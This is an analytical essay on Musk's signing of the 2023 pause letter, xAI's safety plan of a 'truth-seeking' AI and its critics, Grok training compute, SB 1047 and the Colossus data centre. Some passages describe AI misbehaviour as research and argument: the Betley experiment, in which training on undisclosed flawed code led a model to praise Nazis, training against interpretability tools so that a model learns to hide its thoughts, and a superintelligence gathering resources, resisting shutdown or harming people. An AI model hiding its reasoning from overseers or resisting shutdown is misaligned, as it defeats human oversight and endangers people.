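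Both men worked for OpenAI, Brockman was a defendant, and they were testifying eight years after the event. Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. Still, their accounts agree with each other and with Musk's emails from the time about catching up with Google. If they are accurate, Musk had used the same reasoning five years before 2023, so he did not invent it that year to excuse xAI. The accounts also suggest that he preferred leading alone to a joint pause, in which case OpenAI and Google would have had good reason to doubt an offer from him to stop.

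### Telling a conditional supporter from a rival

The owner of a new AI company in March 2023 would have had a reason to sign the letter whether he was a conditional supporter who would stop if the others did, or a rival who wanted the leaders delayed and would break the pause as soon as it suited him. He would have given up nothing by signing, because the letter bound nobody and a company like xAI probably could not have trained anything above the letter's threshold within six months anyway.

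The rule for updating on evidence, Bayes' rule, makes this more exact:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(act | supporter) / P(act | rival)

The two probabilities on the right are the chances that a conditional supporter and a rival would each perform the act. Suppose someone initially thinks Musk is equally likely to be either, and that a supporter would sign with a probability of 90% and a rival with 80%. The signature changes the odds that he is a supporter from 1:1 to 9:8, which raises the probability from 50% to 53%.

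A costly signal, which requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make, moves the odds much further. Suppose an owner is equally likely to be a supporter or a rival, and 40% of supporters but only 5% of rivals would open their data centres to outside inspectors. An owner who does so has an 89% chance of being a supporter, while one who doesn't still has a 39% chance. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry is typical. Making a sacrifice can be strong evidence of sincerity, but not making one is only mild evidence against it, because plenty of sincere people don't make such sacrifices.

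One such signal would have been an offer to stop xAI's training on terms that specified which other laboratories had to stop, above what threshold, from what date, and who would check. No such offer by Musk in 2023 has been reported. His remark that he would press pause if he could does not count, since nobody could have held him to it. He would have risked nothing by offering even precise terms if he was sure that everyone would refuse, so the offer would have needed terms that OpenAI or Google might accept.

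Open inspection would have been more convincing, because Musk could have started it without waiting for anyone. He could have let outsiders see how many chips xAI had and what it was training on them. xAI would have given up some secrets, but a later pause would have been easier to check. xAI did name Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser at its launch (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). The Center warns that AI could destroy humanity, and Hendrycks could have embarrassed the company by resigning, so the appointment had some value as a signal, although an adviser cannot normally stop a training run.

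Musk could most easily have shown that he was sincere by disclosing xAI when he signed. A sincere supporter would have lost much less by this than a rival, because a large part of what a rival stood to gain from signing was the appearance of having no stake in the matter. Disclosure would also have prevented accusations of concealment when the press found the company three weeks later. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed it. Musk answered that the pause letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

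This is a poor answer. A letter that binds nobody depends on its signers' reputations, so their interests matter more than they would in a contract. He could have given a better answer, since The Information had already reported that he wanted to build a competitor to OpenAI.

Musk could also have lobbied for binding rules that applied to xAI. Rules with penalties are one of the few ways to lower the reward for racing alone, so a conditional supporter should strongly want them. His record is mixed. He asked for strong regulation in June 2023 but for years of study in July, and in 2024 he supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Lobbying is also a weaker signal from a company that is behind, because rules for the most powerful models affect the leaders first.

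### The charge of hypocrisy

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, made the best-known version of the charge soon after the letter came out. He said some of the support for it was less well intentioned and amounted to "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up", quoted in TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*. When Musk launched xAI in July, Hoffman told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". In the same interview, he also called Musk one of the great entrepreneurs of the time. Hoffman had interests of his own, as a co-founder of the AI start-up Inflection AI and a former member of OpenAI's board.

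The best reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that the letter asked Musk to slow down too. Few people would call someone a hypocrite for wanting higher taxes for everyone without sending the government extra money. Musk would have been a hypocrite if the other laboratories had stopped and he had carried on, but none of them stopped, so nobody knows what he would have done. The comparison slightly understates what Musk did, because he started a new company in the same month that he asked for a pause, while a taxpayer who sends nothing extra is only carrying on as before.

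OpenAI (2025) went further than Hoffman in its counterclaims of April 2025, alleging that Musk had set out to seize the lead in AI "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". It also claimed that he had supported the moratorium "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up", according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival*. These are a competitor's allegations in a lawsuit, and they fit badly with Musk's statement that he expected no pause. He might still have hoped that the publicity would damage OpenAI's reputation or prompt regulators to act against it, and nothing he said in 2023 rules that out.

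Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that at the trial a year later, Savitt suggested through hours of questioning that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. This fits 2015, when Google led, and 2023, when OpenAI did. But someone who sincerely thought his competitors were careless would behave the same way, so the pattern does not show whether Musk feared for humanity or feared losing.

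Savitt's questions about profit were more effective. Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. When Savitt asked, he agreed that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI had that risk. Conditional support for a pause can explain why Musk built a laboratory, but not why he made it a for-profit company, the kind he considered dangerous. His most likely defence is that donations could not pay for the computing power, as he had told OpenAI in 2018, but OpenAI could defend its own for-profit arm the same way.

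The court did not settle any of this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026), and the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

### Other objections to the pause

Some critics thought Musk and the other signatories were mistaken, whatever their motives. Hoffman argued in the spring that building larger models was the best way to make AI safe, because they "train to align better with human interests". Slowing down, in his view, was therefore less safe. This was a reasonable reading of the models that existed then. The signatories could reply that they were worried about systems more capable than any yet tested, and that good behaviour up to GPT-4's level was limited evidence about how those systems would behave.

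In September Hoffman gave a different reason, according to City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'*. He said bad actors would ignore a pause and good ones would fall behind. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, had also declined to support the pause, because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". Both were describing the case where one side pauses and gets 1 while the other races and gets 4. That is a strong argument against pausing alone or with only some of the others. But the letter asked for a verifiable pause by "all key actors", so the objection defeats it only if such a pause was impossible.

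Musk told Khanna and Gallagher that he had talked about AI safety with senior Chinese leaders on a recent trip, and that the Chinese government would be open to working on an international framework. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said. He was in effect claiming that China had less to gain from racing alone than Americans assumed. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted that such fears would slow China's work enough to matter. Musk conceded that he had "some vested interest in China", so his statements on this point are weaker evidence than they would be from someone without business there.

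Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times in June that the pause was "not plausibly implementable". He was probably right about the letter as written, since it did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. But that is a reason to work out a method of verification, and the letter's supporters could fairly say that nobody would have started without a public demand. Pichai also thought the letter was probably meant as "a conversation starter".

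Musk hurt the cause he had signed for by calling the letter futile. Whether a laboratory should pause can depend on how likely it thinks the others are to pause. When the owner of a competing laboratory announces that he never expected anyone to stop, the others will conclude that he has planned on a race, and they become less willing to stop. The damage is greatest when an offer to stop could have worked. His pessimism makes no difference if racing while others pause is so rewarding that every laboratory would race regardless.

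Musk's defenders can answer that he waited until the letter had visibly failed. By mid-June nearly three months had passed and no leading laboratory had announced a pause. They can also say that Tegmark had not expected an immediate pause either, and that people often vote for candidates who are bound to lose, to show how much support they have. These arguments defend his signing better than they defend what he said afterwards, because he could have told Grok's critics in November that he still recommended a pause and that xAI would stop when the others did.

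## "Maximally truth-seeking" AI as a safety plan

From April 2023, Musk argued that an AI that seeks the truth above all else would want humanity to survive. He could justify founding a third laboratory if this approach was safer than those of OpenAI and Google. He also used "truth-seeking" to mean simpler things, such as getting facts right and not avoiding political controversy, which are much easier to defend than the argument about survival.

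### From TruthGPT to truth, beauty and curiosity

Musk gave an interview to the Fox News host Tucker Carlson on 13 April 2023, the day before the press discovered his company, and Fox broadcast the first part on 17 April. He said he would start "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", as Fortune reported. Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) quotes him adding that this "might be the best path to safety". He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy people "because we are an interesting part of the universe", and compared this to the way people protect chimpanzees, according to ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT*. In the same interview he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", as Gizmodo Australia reported, by which he meant making ChatGPT politically correct.

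By July the name TruthGPT was no longer in use, and xAI stated on its website that its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". At the launch talk, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". In a transcript hosted by Readwise, he defined the search for truth as trying to "minimize the error between what you think is true and what is actually true". He thought a superintelligence would find that "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said he was a huge fan of Mars but found it much less interesting than Earth with people on it.

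He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about what he called the inverse morality problem. A model that has learned exactly what is good has also learned the exact opposite, and a small error might flip it from one to the other. AI researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the wicked double of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

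In November 2025 Musk told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that the three most important things for AI were "truth and beauty and curiosity", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. When Kamath asked him to explain beauty, Musk said it was "harder to describe, but you know it when you see it". On Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots, Musk said that truth would keep an AI from going insane, curiosity would "foster any form of sentience", and a sense of beauty would make the future great.

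Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison interviewed him for Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. This time he derived all of it from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He said that understanding the universe requires being curious and existing, so an AI with that mission would want to spread intelligence and make it last. He said it would also want to know "where will humanity go?" and would therefore keep humanity going.

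### Accuracy, candour and survival

Musk was combining three claims. One is that a model should state facts correctly. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, and OpenAI and Google want accurate models too.

The claim about candour is that developers should not train a model to hold back unpopular conclusions. Musk told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of his harshest critics, partly agree. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that AI companies produce "mealy-mouthed AIs" to avoid offending customers, and that this may bias some answers. But a conclusion can be unpopular because it is wrong, and a developer may have good reason to hold back some true information, such as how to make a dangerous virus.

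The plan rests on the claim that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would keep people alive if it wanted to understand the universe. Making an AI accurate or candid wouldn't necessarily give it that desire. An encyclopedia can be accurate without wanting anything, and a blunt chatbot may have no interest in the universe.

Wanting the truth also doesn't make anyone honest. Psychologists sometimes deceive their volunteers in order to learn how people really behave. In February 2026, Patel raised this problem with Musk, saying that an AI that designs rocket engines must get the physics right but could still lie to the people who asked for the engine. Musk replied that it must at least know "what is physically real". Patel said that people wanted more from it than that, and Musk agreed, though he still thought it "a very big deal". Patel also pointed out that Soviet and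 Nazi physicists had discovered new physics. Musk answered that scientists stuck in such a system do not necessarily believe in it. That may be true of many of them, but Patel's point was that they still did good science for murderous governments.

### Would a curious superintelligence keep people alive?

The argument about survival has four premises:

1. Training can give an AI the goal of understanding the universe.
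2. An AI with that goal would rather preserve what it studies than use it up.
3. It would find humans more interesting than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
4. It would treat well the beings it found interesting.

Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties". With four premises the doubts add up quickly. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, then all four are true with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. (People might also survive for some unrelated reason, so this is not the chance of survival.)

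One problem with this plan is that developers cannot write a goal into a neural network. In reinforcement learning, they reward some behaviours and penalise others, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the rewarded behaviours more likely. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published five days after xAI's launch. In his example, developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most reliably by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and see no reason to let people have children.

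The AI might also have learned to seek complexity in the sense of information theory, in which case it would prefer random noise to everything else, including meaningful writing. A letter drawn at random from the alphabet carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. A letter of ordinary English carries only about one bit, because a reader can usually guess it from the letters before.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the same objection: "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." If Anyone Builds It cites an episode in which Grok, instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims, called itself "MechaHitler". This is good evidence that xAI could not reliably get the behaviour it wanted, but weaker evidence about a future superintelligence, particularly since Yudkowsky and Soares also believe an AI's early training has little bearing on what it will pursue later.

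Musk conceded to Patel that an AI would not "necessarily adhere to its mission". He proposed better tools for looking inside a model, so that engineers could trace a mistake or an attempt to deceive back to the stage of training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, suspected that Musk wanted to use "The Most Forbidden Technique", which is training a model against what such tools reveal and so teaching it to hide its thoughts. Musk didn't say that he would do this, and engineers can use the tools to find a fault without training against them. But when Patel asked what he was waiting for before making this research a hundred times larger, Musk began to say that xAI had "several hundred people", then broke off to explain at length why he preferred the word "engineer" to "researcher". He did not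 make clear how many of those people worked on such tools.

Alexander thought every laboratory had this problem, but that Musk's choice of goal made it harder to recover from a mistake. If an AI follows orders, its owner can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it begins "vivisecting people". If curiosity is its basic goal, it has no reason to stop. Developers also get plenty of practice with obedient AI because customers pay for it, so they can find some of the faults before the systems become dangerous. This seems the strongest practical objection to the plan, since it doesn't depend on guessing what a superintelligence would find interesting. Musk could fairly reply that an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever commanded it. Alexander gave him credit for not wanting to be a dictator, but pointed out that he would still be choosing the AI's goal and would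 be unable to reverse that choice.

Even if that training worked, a curious AI might still harm people. Alexander wrote that curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats out of curiosity, but they returned to less pleasant experiments once they had seen the results. A curious AI might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Mowshowitz added that humanity's future is easiest to predict if humanity goes nowhere.

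The best reply is that human history can't be rerun, whereas a biologist who dissects a fly can get another. An AI that wanted to see how a unique process turned out would have a reason to leave it alone, unless it could simulate the process well enough. However, this assumes the AI is interested in humanity in particular. An AI that wanted to understand the universe might care mostly about general laws, and studying people is an inefficient way to learn those. Mowshowitz complained that Musk switched between understanding and interestingness as if they were the same goal.

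Musk usually argues that people are interesting by comparing them with rocks. Patel objected that the AI would be comparing them with whatever it could make instead. Musk then gave his best argument, that the AI would gain little by getting rid of humanity. Doing so would make room for only a few more robots, all much alike, and the AI "would then lose the information associated with humanity". A rough calculation supports him. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to its inhabitants, and even a slight interest in people might be enough reason to do so.

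But the sacrifice is tiny only if the AI already has the rest of the solar system. Before then, it would depend on the Earth's factories and power stations, and would share the planet with people who might switch it off. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to gather resources and prevent interference, a tendency known as instrumental convergence, and Mowshowitz wrote that Musk needed to explain why curiosity would overcome it. Mowshowitz also asked why the AI would not make its robots different from one another. Alexander predicted that it would scan everyone, keep most of the information, and then get rid of the people.

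The remaining premise, about treatment, is the weakest, because curiosity does not imply concern for anyone's welfare. Alexander imagined an AI that let half of humanity flourish and made the other half suffer, as a control group. Shin was reminded of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them. Musk's own example is little more reassuring. People have made reserves for chimpanzees, as he told Patel, but they have also kept them in laboratories and cut down much of their forest.

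When Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok "would care about expanding human civilization" and that he would remind it who its "daddy" was. He was now relying on an AI that cares about people, whereas in his earlier plan curiosity was supposed to make it unnecessary to train one.

### The danger of teaching a model to lie

Musk has a better argument for truth as a safeguard, one that doesn't depend on a superintelligence finding humans interesting. He told Kamath that an AI could "go insane if you force it to believe things that aren't true", and paraphrased Voltaire's remark that people who believe absurdities can commit atrocities. A mind that reasons well from a false belief can reach bad conclusions about other things too.

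Musk's favourite example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had to bring the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn what it was, so it decided to kill them and bring their bodies there. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. Mowshowitz found this reading strange, since HAL did what its instructions literally required and not what the people who wrote them wanted. Both readings have some merit. The secrecy created the conflict, but HAL resolved it by murder because its goals gave too little weight to human life. An honest AI with the same priorities would also be dangerous. Because HAL is fictional, the story can illustrate Musk's argument but isn't evidence for it.

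A stronger form of the argument is that if developers reward a model for asserting something that the rest of its training implies is false, it has to learn to keep what it says separate from what it has worked out. Overseers want a powerful AI to be bad at this. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues makes the worry more plausible. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class. This suggests that teaching a model to deceive people in one narrow area can damage its behaviour elsewhere.

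Alexander had argued in 2023 that there was little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it start praising Hitler as a result. The later experiment shows that a model's character can turn bad quite suddenly, as Musk feared, but the cause was training on bad behaviour, so it gives no reason to stop teaching a model right from wrong. Alexander also pointed out that if goals flip so easily, a curious AI could turn into one that loves boring moon rocks.

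This defence supports the claim about accuracy more than the claim about candour, because a chatbot can decline to discuss a subject or answer vaguely without saying anything false. The argument also applies to every developer. An owner who trains a model to repeat his mistaken opinions runs the same risk as a company that trains it to be polite.

### The plan as a reason to build

Musk did not expect his opponents to give up, so his plan had to justify adding xAI to the race. According to Shin, he said in July 2023 that AGI was inevitable and that he didn't want a "unipolar" future with one company in control. He added that spectators do not get to decide the outcome.

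Suppose that xAI has a probability q of being the company that builds the first superintelligence. Let r be the risk of disaster if xAI builds it, and R the risk if another company does and xAI never existed. Competition from xAI may also make the others hurry, which raises their risk by h. xAI lowers the total risk only if

q(R − r) > (1 − q)h

With invented figures of 10% for q, 20% for R and 10% for r, the left side is one percentage point. xAI then does good on balance as long as it raises the other companies' risk by less than about 1.1 points. If the truth-seeking plan is no safer than the alternatives, R and r are equal, and xAI does harm if it causes any extra haste. Musk's defenders can answer that a third competitor might lower the others' risk by preventing a monopoly, or that the others might copy a good idea, though a company can publish an idea without building a frontier model.

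Musk's confidence in the plan also affects how far others could trust him to keep to a pause. If he doubts that his own AI would be safe, getting ahead while others pause is worth less to him. Astral Codex Ten quotes him in July 2023 calling the plan "the best thing I can come up with". In February 2026 he told Patel it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over AI vastly more intelligent than people.

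Those words express serious doubts. Rob Bensinger, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that people could still call for an international ban on superintelligence instead of hoping that AI would find them worthy. Musk might say that such a ban is as unrealistic as he thought the pause was. He also seems to want to take part whatever happens. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk said AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't.

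### How anyone could test it

Accuracy is the easiest to test, since anyone can compare a model's answers with established facts. To test candour, evaluators can ask pairs of questions that differ only in which political side the answer would embarrass, including some whose answers would embarrass the model's owner. *Speak of “Safety”, but Mean “Control”* (Huffman, 2026) quotes a supporter of Musk's slogan who wants companies to go further and open their training data and reinforcement learning to outside audit. An audit would show what a company had rewarded, but not what goal the model had learned from it.

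The claim about survival is much harder to check, but researchers could test parts of it on a small scale. They could train several agents to be curious and put them in a simulated world with a colony of creatures, which the agents could either watch or take apart. The researchers could vary how much the agents learn from each option, to see whether they spare the colony even when destroying it would teach them more. They could also put the agents in unfamiliar worlds to see whether the same training had given them the same goal. If the agents regularly took the colony apart, that would be strong evidence against Musk's theory. If they left it alone, that would be only mild evidence for it, because a superintelligence would have many more options than these agents.

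An accurate and outspoken Grok would be hardly any evidence for the claim about survival, since xAI could build one whether or not Grok's distant successors would spare anyone. When Patel asked Musk how he would keep Grok truth-seeking as it became smarter, Musk said that trying was better than not trying and that "the proof will be in the pudding". Judging by results is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot, because the company can find and correct its mistakes, but it is a bad way to find out whether a superintelligence will keep people alive, because they could not try again if it didn't.

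## Warnings and computing power, November 2023 to December 2025

On 1 November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Musk called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity. The next evening he told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would most likely be a force for good, but that the chance of it going bad was not zero. Two days later xAI released its first model. Musk kept giving similar warnings for the next two years, some of which included numbers, while xAI's training runs grew about 170-fold.

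A conditional supporter of a pause and a rival would both behave this way, so the contrast is weak evidence of Musk's motives unless he also gave something up for the sake of his warnings. The closest he came in these two years was an August 2024 post on X supporting a California bill that would have regulated his own company.

### Grok-1 and a number for the danger

xAI released Grok-1 on 4 November 2023, less than four months after the company's public launch. The Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* describes a model with 314 billion parameters, arranged as a "mixture of experts". The network contains eight sub-networks, and the program sends each token through only two of them. About 79 billion parameters therefore do the work on any one token. In the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, N has to be this smaller number, so Grok-1 needed about a quarter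 of the compute that its size suggests.

xAI did not publish the compute. Epoch AI's database *Compute-intensive models* puts it at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of GPT-4's. The estimate is indirect: in xAI's own tests Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and lost to Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and GPT-4, so Epoch AI placed it between them. It gives the figure its "Likely" label, which Epoch AI defines as accurate within a factor of ten. xAI was roughly a year behind OpenAI, which is quick for a company that had hired its first researchers that spring.

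In March 2024 xAI published Grok-1's parameters for anyone to download. A developer can't take back a model released this way, but nobody seriously thought Grok-1 was dangerous, and the release let outsiders examine it. The same month, at Peter Diamandis's Abundance Summit, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. In October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave the same range for AI going bad. In February 2025, eleven days after xAI released Grok 3, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%.

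These estimates are loose, because "going bad" covers much more than annihilation and Musk gave no date for either. They are also fairly high. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%.

Musk's estimates of the risk did not fall as his company grew. This counts somewhat in his favour, because an owner who only wanted to reassure investors and regulators would have played the risk down. But the warnings did him little harm, and saying that AI might end the world also makes it sound like a very capable product. Nor do the warnings justify building AI, since xAI could be either raising or lowering a 20% chance of disaster.

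### The first Grok above GPT-4

Grok-2 followed on 13 August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), xAI trained it on 20,000 H100s with the cloud company Oracle. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.4 times GPT-4's. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier for xAI's first chips, training on that many H100s would have taken about seven weeks.

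Grok-2 was therefore probably the first Grok that xAI trained with more compute than GPT-4. xAI was still training it in late March 2024 and released it almost seventeen months after the pause letter, almost eleven months after a six-month pause would have ended. A pause of exactly six months would not have stopped any training run at xAI, regardless of the chips Musk bought in 2023, but a longer moratorium might have stopped Grok-2 and every later Grok.

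Grok-2 probably used more compute than GPT-4, but its estimated lead is smaller than the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its estimate for Grok-2 could be off by a factor of three. If the two errors are independent and the factor of three is also a 90% range, the chance that Grok-2 used more compute is about two in three. xAI said that it did, and Epoch AI relied partly on that statement, but xAI would have needed GPT-4's compute figure to check, and OpenAI had never published it. Grok 3, released on 17 February 2025, nearly 23 months after the letter, almost certainly used more compute than GPT-4. Even a third of its estimated compute would be well above the top of GPT-4's range.

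Compute is only a proxy for "more powerful", since data and methods matter too. To measure how closely the two are linked, Epoch AI estimated models' compute from their test scores alone, then compared the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, scored like one with more than four times its compute. Epoch AI left out models that do extra computation while answering, working through a question in many steps, because their scores may follow a different pattern.

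Grok-2 was also more capable than GPT-4 in xAI's published tests, where it beat GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4, in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. But compute and ability can rank models differently, and anyone designing a pause would have had to choose between them. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but can't test a model's ability until the model exists. However, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year.

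Grok-2 was one of several strong models, and with it xAI had caught up with its rivals but did not lead them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had all come out in the three months before Grok-2, each trained with an estimated 3.6 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### A bill that would have covered xAI

On 26 August 2024, thirteen days after Grok-2's release, Musk wrote on X that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). The state legislature had less than a week left to vote on the bill.

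Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. (Quartz described these as alternatives, but the final text required both.) Developers of such models would have had to:

- write and follow a safety protocol, and test whether the model could cause mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
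- protect it from hackers and report safety incidents to the state;
- protect employees who reported dangers;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

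OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government (Fortune, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, the investor Marc Andreessen, and Ro Khanna, who had discussed AI regulation with Musk the year before, also opposed it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, endorsed the argument that it would essentially kill open-source AI. Hinton supported the bill, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after helping to get it amended.

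The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Fortune (2024).

### What the bill would have cost

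Musk had good reason to expect that the bill would apply to xAI. A week after his post he announced that 100,000 H100s were running in Memphis, and he had already said that Grok 3 would need about that many. At 35% utilisation those chips would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days.

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in the same month, are 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have taken effect at the start of 2025 and, on these figures, covered Grok 3 but neither of the other two models. Such rules usually affect the leading companies first, but SB 1047's threshold was based on training compute, and xAI was catching up by doing the biggest training runs.

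xAI could have afforded to comply with the rules. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and at the same price per operation Grok 3 would have cost about $450 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation would then have been about $45 million, less than 0.2% of investors' $24 billion valuation of xAI in May 2024. Audits and paperwork would have cost far less than a training run. A lawsuit after a real disaster could have cost much more, but developers could already be sued under existing law.

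Complying with the bill would have taken more staff time and caused more delay at xAI than at its main rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by then, so much of the bill would have obliged them to keep promises they had already made. xAI had no published framework and a smaller staff to write one. Meta had the most to lose, since it gives away its models' parameters and cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

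Musk also annoyed people whose help he needed. Andreessen's firm had invested in xAI that spring.

A rival also had reasons to support the bill. Musk had sued OpenAI again three weeks before his post, and OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. Suppose a conditional supporter in his position had a 60% chance of endorsing SB 1047 and a rival had a 30% chance. The post then raises the probability that he was a conditional supporter from 50% to 67%, while signing the pause letter raises it only to 53%. These numbers are again invented, but the endorsement deserves more weight than the letter because the bill named a threshold, was close to becoming law, and would have bound xAI even if no other laboratory had cooperated.

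Musk also backed Donald Trump, who had promised less AI regulation. Under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. Hetzner noted that Biden's successor could easily undo the order. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, days after the Republican Party adopted a draft platform that promised to repeal it, and he spent more than $250 million on the election. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3. Musk had plenty of other reasons to back Trump, and nothing shows that he asked for the repeal. But anyone who counts his post supporting SB 1047 as evidence that he wanted regulation should also count his election spending as evidence against it.

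### Colossus

The 100,000 GPUs were the first stage of Colossus, xAI's data-centre complex in and around Memphis. Musk said his team built it from start to finish in 122 days. According to gentic.news, a project of that size would normally take 18 to 36 months. It counts the 122 days up to a first training run in July 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks such sites through satellite images and company statements, lists only the equivalent of 25,000 H100s as working on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. Musk's claim is therefore plausible if the 122 days ran from early May to September, but the whole cluster was not running in July.

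xAI saved time by converting an old Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. It used standardised racks with liquid cooling, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes, and generated electricity from gas while it waited for the grid.

Colossus was the largest AI data centre in the world until Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana overtook it in June 2025. xAI said it doubled Colossus to 200,000 GPUs in a further 92 days, which would mean by early December 2024. Epoch AI thinks the second half was not fully online until February 2025. Both may be right, since GPUs can be installed before they are ready for work. After xAI added 30,000 newer chips in 2025, the site had the computing power of about 276,000 H100s.

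On 7 March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of nearly a million square feet in Memphis for Colossus 2. Within six months it had installed enough cooling for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, The Decoder reported, and Epoch AI estimates that the chips were running by October. Each GB200 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so this stage alone matched all of the first Colossus.

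Electricity was harder to get than chips. The first site needed about 250 megawatts, more than the Memphis utility could connect in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental lawyers photographed 35 of them from the air in spring 2025. In July the county gave xAI a permit for 15.

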